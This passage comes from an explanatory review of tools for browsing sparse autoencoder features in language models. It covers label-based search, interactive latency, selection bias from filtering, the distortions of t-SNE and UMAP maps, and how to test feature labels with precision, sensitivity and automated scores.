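In their example, an analyst typed "plant" and accepted a longer wording that mentioned cultivation and agriculture. The software pointed to the early layers. The analyst chose the fourth and found feature 983, the one with the label about plants, on a map of that layer's features. A chart on the feature's page plots how strongly each sample text activated the feature against how closely the text matches the label. A text that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly suggests that the label leaves something out, which is how the analyst found the factory. The analyst then typed in new sentences and steered the model as it continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Turning the feature up produced more mentions of plants, and turning it down moved the text toward the surroundings and the narrator's feelings.

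The path from query to SAE to feature to test is the most complete of any tool here, and its second half can correct a bad label. But the analyst sees the correction only after opening the feature's page, and the labels determine which pages she is likely to open. They also determine which layer the tool recommends. Suppose one SAE has an excellent feature for the concept but little else related to it. It might rank 5th of 26 at the first cutoff, 20th at the second and 24th at the third, averaging about 16th, while a layer with hundreds of loosely related labels ranks first. An analyst who trusts the recommendation would never open the SAE with the best feature.

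ConceptViz also lets analysts find features without relying on labels. The analyst selects tokens in a sentence, and the software lists other features that are strongly active on the same tokens. In a second example, selecting names such as Superman and Batman brought up feature 9638, which also responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The analyst concluded that the feature was about characters from entertainment franchises, a category that few people would have thought to search for. This method can find only features that are active on text the analyst enters.

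The labels had some influence even here. Other features on the list were in parts of the map with technical, medical and scientific labels, which counted against them before anyone had read their examples. The analyst checked one, and its strongest examples were indeed a mixture of unrelated concepts. But the analyst had to open the feature's page to check this, and an analyst in a hurry would have relied on the map.

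### Waiting for results

The number of pages an analyst reaches also depends on how fast the tool responds. Zgraggen tested this in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018) with 24 students, most of whom were taking a data science course. They explored data on cars, wines and the US census in sessions of up to 12 minutes and said aloud whatever they found interesting. Each student used three versions of the same tool. The instant version showed charts in about a tenth of a second. The delayed version took 6 or 12 seconds per chart, depending on the student's group. The progressive version took as long as the delayed one to finish a chart, but showed a rough chart at once and refined it in ten steps.

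| | Instant | Progressive | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights per minute | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of possible charts viewed per minute | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
| Selections made to compare charts, per minute | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 |

The delayed version was significantly worse than the other two on all three measures. Progressive charts did about as well as instant ones, except that students made fewer than half as many selections with them. Whether the delay was 6 or 12 seconds made no consistent difference. Much shorter delays can matter too. Liu and Heer reported in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014) that an extra half second reduced users' activity, the share of the data they covered, and the rate at which they made observations, drew generalizations and formed hypotheses.

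Zgraggen counted true and false insights equally in this experiment. People with fast tools reported more insights, but we can't tell from it whether they were right more often. One student said that the delay gave time to think, but added that people who use the wait to form an idea might miss what they would have found by playing with the data.

Delays in a feature browser would probably affect which questions people ask. Software can prepare feature pages and a few standard rankings in advance, but not every combination of filter, dataset and ranking, as Zgraggen notes of charts. The prepared pages and rankings load quickly, while a new ranking or a steering run takes longer. If analysts respond to delays as these students did, they will stick to what is prepared and see the features that the designer's rankings favor. A progressive ranking could help by showing scores from the first thousand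 texts and refining them as more are processed. The early scores would be least reliable for rare features, because a small sample may contain few or none of the texts that activate them.

### What a filter does to the rest of the list

Filtering on one variable also changes the distribution of related variables, and users do not notice the change when those variables are out of view. Suppose a medical researcher keeps only the patients who take a certain heart drug. These patients will also be older than average, and if age is not on the screen, the researcher may blame the drug for an effect of age. In *Adaptive Contextualization*, Gotz, Sun and Cao (2016) call this selection bias and study it in data with far more variables than a screen can show.

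A list of features filtered by error rate has the same weakness. Suppose the news classifier makes more mistakes on short articles because they contain less information, and 20 percent of the 6,144 features are active mainly on short articles. If 30 percent of these features pass the filter, compared with 5 percent of the rest, the filtered list contains about 370 short-article features and 245 others. The share of short-article features has risen from one-fifth to three-fifths, but SAEfarer's table has no column for article length that would show this.

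The analyst sees only what the features seem to be about. If many short articles are stock market briefs, she will find many features for share prices and may conclude that financial vocabulary confuses the classifier, even though the same vocabulary might cause no trouble in long articles. Reading more of the filtered list would only strengthen her belief, since every page comes from the same skewed selection. She could test that belief by comparing error rates among articles of similar length, but she would first have to suspect that length mattered.

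*Adaptive Contextualization Methods for Combating Selection Bias during High-Dimensional Visualization* (Gotz, Sun and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that measures selection bias after each step of an analysis, displays it, and helps the user avoid it. A feature browser could do this with a small panel that compares the features before and after a filter by typical article length, activation rate and news category. *Selection-Bias-Corrected Visualization via Dynamic Reweighting* (Borland and colleagues) describes a method that corrects the charts themselves by changing how much each item counts. In the example, features for short articles would count for less until they again made up a fifth of the total.

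These remedies should be easier to apply to a model than to patients, because the analyst has the whole dictionary and can run the classifier on as many new articles as she likes. But they work only for properties that someone has measured, such as an article's word count, so they can't account for a property of the features that nobody has yet thought to record.

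## Two-dimensional maps of features

Many feature browsers offer a map alongside search and rankings, on which the software tries to place similar features close together. The analyst with the misfiled Business stories might notice a cluster of 30 dots, see that several have labels about technology companies, and open those features' pages first. She might also conclude that the classifier represents companies with a distinct group of features, and that this group is closely related to the gadget features in the next cluster. The map gives her a decent reason to open the pages but much weaker support for these conclusions.

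Such a map is a projection, a two-dimensional picture of points with many more dimensions. For the news classifier, the software has to reduce each feature's direction from 768 numbers to two coordinates. No arrangement can keep every distance. For example, 769 points can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Each projection method therefore keeps some relationships and loses others. The two best-known methods for maps with visible clusters are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), from 2008, and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), from 2018.

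### How t-SNE and UMAP place the dots

t-SNE first turns distances in the original space into neighbor shares. If feature i has position xᵢ, the share it gives to feature j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers every feature except i. The numerator is large for close features and falls very quickly with distance, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. The width σᵢ controls how far the neighborhood of feature i reaches. The software adjusts it separately for each feature until the shares are spread over a chosen effective number of neighbors, the perplexity. It then combines the two directions into one value for the pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of features.

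On the map, feature i has position yᵢ, and the closeness of a pair is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs. This value falls more slowly with distance than the exponential does, so moderately similar features can spread out instead of crowding together. The software starts from some arrangement of dots and moves them to reduce

cost = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

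Suppose a pair has p = 0.01, but the map gives it only q = 0.001. Its term in the sum is 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.023. If the two values are swapped, the term is about −0.002, so the sum does not directly penalize drawing two unrelated features close together. It does so indirectly, because all the q values add up to 1, and placing unrelated features close together leaves less for real neighbors. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a system of forces in which neighbors attract each other and all points repel each other until they settle.

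UMAP starts by linking each feature to its nearest neighbors, 15 of them by default, and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1. If v is the closeness of a pair on the map, also between 0 and 1, the cost of the pair is

−w log v − (1 − w) log(1 − v)

The first part pulls linked features together on the map, and the second pushes unlinked features apart. UMAP uses stronger attraction than t-SNE, so it produces more compact clusters from the same data.

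### What a reader can take from a map

Both methods are designed mainly to preserve which features are near each other, so their maps are most reliable for small neighborhoods. de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE preserved local structure best. The features plotted closest to a given feature are therefore good candidates for similar features, although some won't be similar and some similar features will be plotted elsewhere.

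Distances between islands mean much less. With 2σ² = 1, a feature at distance 5 has a numerator of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, and a feature at distance 10 has one of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Both are practically zero, so doubling an island's distance in the original space would hardly change the loss for any given map. The islands' positions on the map depend largely on the starting arrangement and the general repulsion between dots.

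The map loses information about density because the width σ is adjustable. If the features in one group are typically 1 apart and those in another are 10 apart, the software makes σ ten times larger in the second group, and the shares come out the same. Both groups then get about the same room per feature, so an island's area mostly reflects how many features are on it rather than how varied they are.

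A two-dimensional map can also place a feature that belongs between two groups inside one of them. De Bodt and colleagues point out that in a map of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a feature that responds to both companies and gadgets could appear in either group's cluster, which would make the two groups look more separate than they are.

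### The same map from weaker clusters

Even a wide gap around a cluster on a t-SNE map may correspond to very little separation in the original space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, using a property of the neighbor shares that a small example can show.

In an example with four features in two pairs, the squared distance is 1 within each pair and 9 between features from different pairs, so the distances are 1 and 3. With 2σ² = 4, about 79 percent of each feature's shares go to its partner, and the other two features split the remaining 21 percent. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, so features in the other pair are only 4 percent further away than the partner. But the addition multiplies every term in the numerator and the denominator by the same number, exp(−25), which cancels out. The shares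 are still 79 and 21 percent, and t-SNE draws the same map.

Bergam and colleagues measure the separation with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and 0 for clusters with no separation. In the example, it falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

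The theorem extends this to any dataset of n points divided into two or more clusters, with at least two points in each and a well-defined silhouette score. For every number ε above 0 and up to 1, another dataset of n points has a score ε times the original, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps for both at every perplexity. The possible maps are all the arrangements at which the cost has stopped changing, including the best one. Bergam and colleagues also built such an "impostor" from real measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original's.

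Features on one island really are closer to each other than to the rest, though perhaps only slightly, because an impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbors. The theorem's construction may also need as many as n − 1 dimensions. For the news classifier's 6,144 features, that would be 6,143 dimensions, about eight times as many as the classifier has, so the theorem does not guarantee that an impostor exists for this map. Many software pipelines also compress the data before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, but Bergam and colleagues still got similar maps from clusters of very different strength.

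But feature maps are probably close to the troublesome case. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular, so most pairs of features are about equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE is highly unstable on such data. They started with 200 points exactly equally far apart, changed the squared distances by at most 1 percent, and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes. In another test, they drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. This point became the nearest neighbor of most others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. UMAP was less affected by a single added point, but it was just as unstable when all the distances were nearly equal.

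The paper also gives evidence against using these maps to look for outliers, which is a common practice. Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE map of a large dataset cannot separate a point from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote the point is in the original data. In their experiments, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the width. In one dataset of financial transactions, t-SNE mixed 50 fraudulent users in with 5,000 ordinary ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that keeps the two directions of greatest variation, separated most of the fraudulent users. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters.

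### Maps that change and maps that don't

One way to check a map is to make it again, because both methods usually involve some randomness and a second run can give a different picture. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested this with UMAP on 31 datasets. Using the default settings, they made up to 1,000 maps of each dataset, with fewer for the largest ones. They lined the maps up, since rotating or flipping a map doesn't change its content, and then measured how far the dots had moved.

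Some datasets produced nearly the same map on every run, while the maps of others varied a great deal. For one artificial dataset made of circles, the number of visible clusters differed from run to run, so two analysts with identical settings could have disagreed about how many there were. Another dataset was a single round cloud of points with no clusters, but UMAP drew denser and emptier patches in the same places each time, and the median of 1,000 maps looked almost identical to a single map. An analyst who reran UMAP on this dataset as a precaution would have become more confident in a pattern that was only noise.

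For unstable maps, Nylund and colleagues suggest plotting each dot at its median position and showing how much it moves. For maps that are stable but wrong, they change the data slightly before each run by adding noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1 or 5 percent reduced the false patches without much effect on standard measures of map quality, but larger amounts damaged small neighborhoods. They have not yet tested whether people draw better conclusions from the resulting maps.

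### How researchers read these maps

Researchers in other fields often read more from projections than the methods preserve. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Comparing clusters was the most common way to interpret a projection, appearing in 65 percent of the papers, while only 7 percent discussed outliers. Some papers treated the distance between two clusters as a measure of how different they were, even though the method did not preserve that distance. Many also used visible separation as an informal test. In one, physicists projected readings from an "electronic tongue" and took the separation of honeys from different flowers as confirmation that the sensor could tell them apart.

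Cashman and colleagues also found papers that ran t-tests on projected coordinates. They describe such data as "double-dipped" because the projection has already altered the data before the test. An analyst can make a similar mistake with a feature map by drawing a line around a cluster of dots and then testing whether the dots inside it are closer to each other than to the dots outside. The result will be positive because she used the distances between dots to decide where to draw the line.

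Most of the 71 papers used PCA, which preserves large distances better than t-SNE does, so comparing clusters was not always a mistake. Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common but give no rate for it. Their sample was also small and included only papers with more than five citations whose text they could easily download.

People who design visual analytics tools make the same errors. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on such tools, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. It concluded from earlier experiments that the two methods suit tasks such as finding a point's neighbors or finding clusters, but not judging distances, density or how clearly known classes separate. Tool designers used the methods for both kinds of task, and 44 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the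 12 practitioners interviewed for the study said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might object to an alternative.

"Misuse" here means a mismatch between the method and the task, so the review does not show how many of the papers' conclusions were false. Jeon was also one of Cashman's coauthors, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Jeon and colleagues disagree with Bergam's group about outliers. They rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding outliers because participants in an experiment found them better with these methods than with PCA. Both findings could hold if the maps show which dots sit a little apart from a cluster but not how extreme the most remote ones are.

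### What "close" means on a feature map

Software also needs a definition of similarity before it can draw a feature map. Concept Explorer, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler built to help people discover features, compares written explanations of the features. They took 36,864 SAE features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, and collected the 16 strongest examples of each from 1.7 million sentences. GPT-5 mini wrote a short explanation of each feature, and another model turned each explanation into a vector. The map shows those vectors, so two dots are close if a language model described the features in similar words.

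Concept Explorer uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, to avoid one crowded picture. HUMAP links similar explanations in a graph and takes random walks along the links. The explanations that the walks visit most often become landmarks, each representing a region of the graph around it. HUMAP then maps only the landmarks, and can repeat the process to get a coarser level. The user starts at a coarse level, picks a landmark, and asks for a new map of its region. In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers represented 20 features. The new map separated programming symbols from list separators and from a group that included placeholder markers in double angle brackets.

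The brackets may come from the method. The prompt to GPT-5 mini had double angle brackets around the active token in each example, and several explanations mention them as if they were part of the original text. One describes interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". If GPT-5 mini misread the notation, some features may be near each other because of how Marcílio-Jr and Eler presented the examples. Errors in explanations affect any use of labels, and on a map like this they also produce clusters.

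Other definitions of similarity would give different maps. A map of decoder directions compares what the features add to the model's activations, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A co-activation map compares when features are active, for instance by dividing the number of texts that activate both features by the number that activate at least one.

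| Map built from | Two dots are close if | A pair that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | a language model described them similarly | a feature for factories and one for vegetation, both labeled "plants" |
| Decoder directions | they change the activations in similar ways | two features for company names that are never active in the same story |
| Co-activation | they are active on the same texts | "Google" and "quarterly earnings", which often occur together |

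An analyst who wants to know what the classifier might confuse would do best with a map based on the features' directions, while one who wants to know which features occur together in the misfiled stories needs a map based on co-activation. A co-activation map also depends on whether the software counts texts or tokens. If it counts tokens, two near-duplicate features could end up far apart, because the news classifier's SAE limits how many features can be active on a token and the two might rarely be active on the same one.

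### A graph in place of a map

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) add another view beside the UMAP view in their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer. The analyst first loads a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the tool keeps only the features whose explanations resemble one of them. The new view then uses those features' own vectors. Filtering reduces the clutter from the roughly 65,000 features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, but it also removes any feature with a bad explanation.

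The tool then draws a ball mapper graph. It sets a radius and picks features as centers until every feature is within that radius of a center. Each center and the features within its radius form a ball, which becomes a node in the graph. A line connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. The tool measures distances in the original space, so the flattening does not affect which features belong to a node. In one case, two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbors in the original space and shared a node, while the UMAP view distorted the distance between them. In another, a node containing features for sugar, honey and bee connected food to animals.

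The graph also depends on choices. A larger radius gives fewer nodes and more lines. By default, the tool shrinks the radius until no node has more than five features, which may partly explain why Yan and colleagues saw many small clusters in the middle layers where UMAP showed two large ones. One of the tool's two layouts places each node at the average UMAP position of its features, so distances between nodes in that layout are no more reliable than distances on the map.

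### Checking one island

The analyst can check her island of 30 company features without relying on the picture. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, divide t-SNE and UMAP into two phases, building the graph of neighbors and drawing it, and they measure the graph before anything is drawn. They need a list of which points ought to belong together, which could come from known categories or from a separate clustering. For each point they compute

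precision = weight of its links to the same group / weight of all its links

recall = members of the group it links to / all other members of the group

Suppose a company feature has 18 equally weighted links, 12 of them to the other 29 company features. Its precision is 12/18, or 67 percent, and its recall is 12/29, or 41 percent. For 30 features picked at random from 6,144, the precision would be around half a percent. A map can't properly show a group that is absent from the graph it was drawn from. If a group is strong in the graph but scattered on the map, that points to a fault in how the map was drawn.

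She should choose the group without using the map, because UMAP made the island out of these same links. She could instead list all the features that respond to company names in a set of test sentences, whether or not they are on the island. The check also doesn't measure how separate the group is, since an impostor dataset has the same neighbors in the same order, so she needs the actual distances as well. If the average cosine similarity is 0.40 within the group and 0.38 between it and the gadget features, the gap on the map is mostly an effect of the method.

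Finally, she could remake the map several times with slightly altered data and see whether the group stays together. She would still have to experiment on the model to learn whether the classifier treats these features as a family. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of UMAP, also recommends experimentally validating anything a user finds in a UMAP picture.

### Maps as a way to navigate

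These problems don't justify removing maps from feature browsers. de Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's creator Leland McInnes, defend maps as tools for exploration that suggest hypotheses to test later. Their own maps revealed unexpected patterns, such as a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They argue that critics single out projections unfairly, since clustering algorithms also depend on subjective choices and arguably distort data more by forcing every point into a group. In a map of 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, both t-SNE and UMAP produced separate clusters for recognizable topics such as video games and mathematics. PCA produced a blur because its two directions captured less than 7 percent of the variation. Feature explanations are also short English texts, so a map of them should show recognizable topics.

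Errors in a map do little harm when it is used for navigation. If a dot is in the wrong cluster, the analyst loses only the two minutes it takes to read its page. A map also helps when she doesn't know what to search for, because it works without a query. It is less reliable for finding rare features. Concept Explorer treats dots far from any dense group as candidates for rare concepts, but UMAP often places outliers inside clusters. A feature with an unusual explanation may also still be active often. A list sorted by activation rate would be a safer place to look for rare features.

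Some experimental evidence suggests that maps help people find clusters. In a user study that Jeon and colleagues cite, participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP, but judged the distances between clusters better with methods such as PCA. But finding a cluster is only part of finding a useful feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler, and Yan and colleagues, support their tools with examples they found themselves. These examples show that a map can lead to an interesting feature, but not that it does so faster or more often than a search box or a ranked list.

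A browser can keep most of the map's benefit by using it only to get the analyst to the right area. When she clicks on a dot in SAE Semantic Explorer, the tool highlights the three nearest features. If a browser finds the nearest features in the original space and lists them beside the map with their similarity scores, she can continue from the list and ignore the dots' positions.

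## Working out what one feature means

After finding a feature through a search, a ranking or a map, the analyst has to turn a column of snippets on the feature's page into a short description. Suppose the label at the top reads "lawsuits against technology companies", and 19 of the 20 top-activating examples are about such lawsuits. She copies the label into her table and opens the next feature. She could easily be wrong, because the 20 examples come from the extreme top of the feature's activation range, the browser shows only a few words around the point of highest activation in each one, and she read the label before the examples.

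### Clear patterns in the top ten

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about top examples. It studied BERT, the language model that Google released in 2018 and that the news classifier is a version of. The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and read the ten that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

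Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets for random directions, though there was no reason to think these directions represented anything. A clear theme in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit of the model. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

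This happens partly because of how BERT arranges sentences. It turns each one into a point with 768 coordinates and puts similar sentences near each other. The four collections occupy regions separate enough that a simple classifier could tell them apart by their coordinates. The sentences farthest in any direction within one region are neighbors, so they have something in common, but the sentences farthest in that direction within another region have something else in common.

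SAE features should be less prone to this. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so it always has a top ten, while an SAE feature is inactive on most text. But the choice of text can still hide part of what a feature responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature active only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. On a collection of philosophy texts, it would look like a perfect Socrates feature. Paulo and colleagues found that the scores of automatic labels barely changed when the examples came from a different corpus than the SAE's training text. This is reassuring, though two broad collections of web text probably differ less than Quora and novels do.

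Some labels on public feature pages are also wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used their own sentences to test features of Llama 3.1 8B from Neuronpedia. A feature labeled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", even in "coffin". Another, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also activated on a photographer's exposure settings. A third had a label about Morocco but responded to various words containing "mor". They found good features too, such as a different coffee feature that worked in English, German and Japanese. Because they picked the features by hand, their study shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

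### What the snippet leaves out

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) incidentally measured how much is lost when software cuts an example short. They kept ten tokens on either side of the activating token and ran each snippet through the model again. A feature passed if at least 90 percent of its snippets still activated it. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, 51 percent of the features failed, and in SAEs with a million features, 79 percent did. More than one in ten of a failing feature's snippets lacked context that the activation depended on, and a person reading them would not know what was missing.

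Kerrigan and colleagues report that the doctoral students who tried SAEfarer often asked to see the whole article. Some needed it to distinguish the model's errors from mistakes in the dataset's categories. Automatic labelers also lack the full text. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 32 tokens per example and expected it to do badly on features that depend on longer passages.

### Precision and sensitivity

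The analyst can check the lawsuit label with two samples. First she takes 100 passages at random from all those that activate the feature, at any strength, and finds that 45 are about lawsuits against technology companies. Then she collects 200 passages that are about such lawsuits, without looking at the feature, and finds that it is active on 60 of them. If we treat the feature as a detector for the concept in its label,

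precision = activating passages that fit the label / all activating passages = 45/100 = 45%

sensitivity = fitting passages that activate the feature / all fitting passages = 60/200 = 30%

Even allowing for sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way for the first figure and 6 for the second, both are far below the 95 percent she saw in the top examples. If she uses the feature to count lawsuits, more than half of what she counts will be something else, and she will miss 70 percent of the actual lawsuits.

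She can also check the two figures against each other, because both depend on the number of passages that fit the label and activate the feature. If 1,000 passages in her corpus activate the feature, 450 of them fit the label. Those 450 should be 30 percent of all fitting passages, so the corpus should contain about 1,500 passages about such lawsuits. If it contains only 500, one of her samples is unrepresentative, perhaps because she wrote the 200 passages herself and they don't resemble real news.

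She rereads the 55 passages that did not fit and sees that 35 are about other companies in court. This suggests a broader label, which she tests on 200 new passages.

| Label | Fits top examples | Fits random activating passages | Feature active on fitting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits against technology companies | 19 of 20 | 45 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Legal disputes involving companies | 20 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 24 of 200 |

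The broader label raises precision to 80 percent but lowers sensitivity to 12 percent. No short label does well on both measures. An accurate entry in her table would be longer: "Some legal disputes involving companies, most strongly technology companies. One activating passage in five is about something else. Inactive on most passages about such disputes." She found the broader label by reading the same 100 passages used to calculate its precision, so she should also check the 80 percent on a fresh sample.

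Weak activations may hardly matter to the model, in which case a random sample gives them too much weight. She could instead weight each passage by its activation. If the 45 fitting passages have an average activation of 6 and the other 55 an average of 2, the fitting ones supply 270 of the 380 total activation, or 71 percent. That figure is more relevant to what the feature contributes to the model's activations, while the 45 percent is more relevant if she wants to use the feature as a detector.

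Papers define these words in opposite ways. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" as above. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the feature is active, so their sensitivity is the share of activating passages that the label covers, which is 45 percent here. In their terms, labels written from top examples have higher specificity but lower sensitivity than labels written from the whole range, because they rule out inactive passages well but often miss weak activations.

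### Features that miss their own concept

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't lower the score. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples of a feature, asked for new passages with the same properties, and checked how many activated the feature. In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, they looked at 1,347 that an analyst would have most reason to trust, because they had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 (6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2 percent) on a fifth or fewer.

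To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages, human annotators compared 62 of the failures with the features' real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the failures as indistinguishable, compared with 83 percent of the real examples. A few failures may have occurred because the generated passage opened with the trigger words, which gave the model no earlier context. However, the 6 percent may be too low for the SAE as a whole, because the study left out rare features and all those that had failed the snippet test.

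Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active instead. A mathematics feature, for example, may be inactive on algebra if there is a separate algebra feature. Zhang and Wang describe another cause, which they call sharding, in which two features add nearly the same direction to the model but are active in different contexts. In one SAE, the first was active on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens in total and the second on 57, but both were active on only 7. An analyst who found only one of them would probably describe it too broadly or fail to notice the other.

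### How software scores a label

Nobody can draw two samples by hand for every feature, so researchers use language models to estimate how well labels fit. One method Paulo and colleagues propose is detection, in which a language model reads the label and a set of passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In simulation, the older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Fuzzing is a middle option in which the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Across 81 labels, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

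A detection score depends heavily on the test passages. Suppose a model applies the lawsuit label perfectly to 100 random activating passages and 100 random inactive ones. It accepts 45 of the activating passages and rejects all 100 inactive ones, because hardly any random passage is about a lawsuit against a technology company. Its accuracy is 145 out of 200, or 72.5 percent. If the activating passages came from the top of the range, where the label fits 95 percent, the score would be 97.5 percent. Neither score would change if the feature's sensitivity were 100 percent instead of 30, because neither test includes passages that fit the label but leave the feature inactive. If the activating passages were random but all 100 inactive ones were about such lawsuits, the model would accept every inactive passage, and its accuracy would fall to 22.5 percent. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that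 the choice of inactive examples needs work.

Simulation has a different weakness. It is expensive, so researchers usually run it on a few top examples and a few random passages, which rewards labels that fit the top. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compared it with separate measures on about 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The tenth of the neurons with the best simulation scores did only slightly better than the rest on two of the measures and worse on purity, which is high when the strongest activations all fit the label. Another of their measures, clarity, tests whether someone could use the label to write text that activates the feature:

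clarity = |2 × (share of pairs in which the written passage activates the feature more than an ordinary one) − 1|

A share of 80 percent gives a score of 0.6, and a share of 50 percent gives 0. One feature was labeled "belt" but was active on the idiom "under someone's belt". The label did well on existing text, but its clarity was low because text written about belts did not activate the feature.

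Zhang and Wang give the language model three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the passages correctly about 64 percent of the time for most features, but 62 percent for the quarter that accounted for the largest share of total activation. The drop is small but unwelcome, because analysts will meet these features most often when they ask what a model is doing. In a test with 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared correct descriptions with ones that swapped medium and high activations. Ranking scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

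### People predicting from five images

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people to do the simulation task. They trained an SAE on an image model's activations for bird photographs and picked two of its most active features, one for bare branches and one for water. For each feature, participants saw five top-activating images, each divided into 16 squares marked low, medium or high, and wrote what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the 16 values for each of ten new images, five from the top-activating images and five chosen at random.

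Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 people and removed five whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Most of the remaining 16 identified branches and water, but their predictions were less good. The average correlation with the true values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with wide differences between people. Gemma, a language model that worked from written captions of the squares, scored 0.66 and 0.88.

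The feature was inactive everywhere on six of the 20 test images. The main comparison excludes these six because a correlation can't be computed for them. But they can be used to check whether people expect the feature where it is absent, and only 7 of the 16 participants got all or nearly all of them right. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. On the remaining 14 images, people's scores and Gemma's had a correlation of 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be slight or strong.

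Excluding the five participants makes sense for the study's main purpose, validating an automated score, but they should count as failures when estimating how often people can name a concept from five top images. Both features were also visible, everyday things, and half the test images again came from the top of the range. The study therefore probably makes the task look easier than it is for a typical feature.

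### Reading the label first

Those participants gave their own descriptions before seeing any label, whereas someone using a feature browser usually sees the label first. Experiments with charts suggest that this order could matter. *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics* (Cho, Wesslen and colleagues, 2017) studied anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on one piece of information, often the first. What participants saw at the start affected which views of the data they preferred and how their analysis proceeded. An analyst who starts from the label "lawsuits" may likewise focus on the legal words in each snippet.

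The order of pages may also matter. In *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* (2018), Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair asked people how clearly the groups in a scatterplot were separated. Under some conditions, people judged the same plot differently depending on which plots they had seen first. Similarly, a feature with a loose theme could look better or worse after several with very clear themes.

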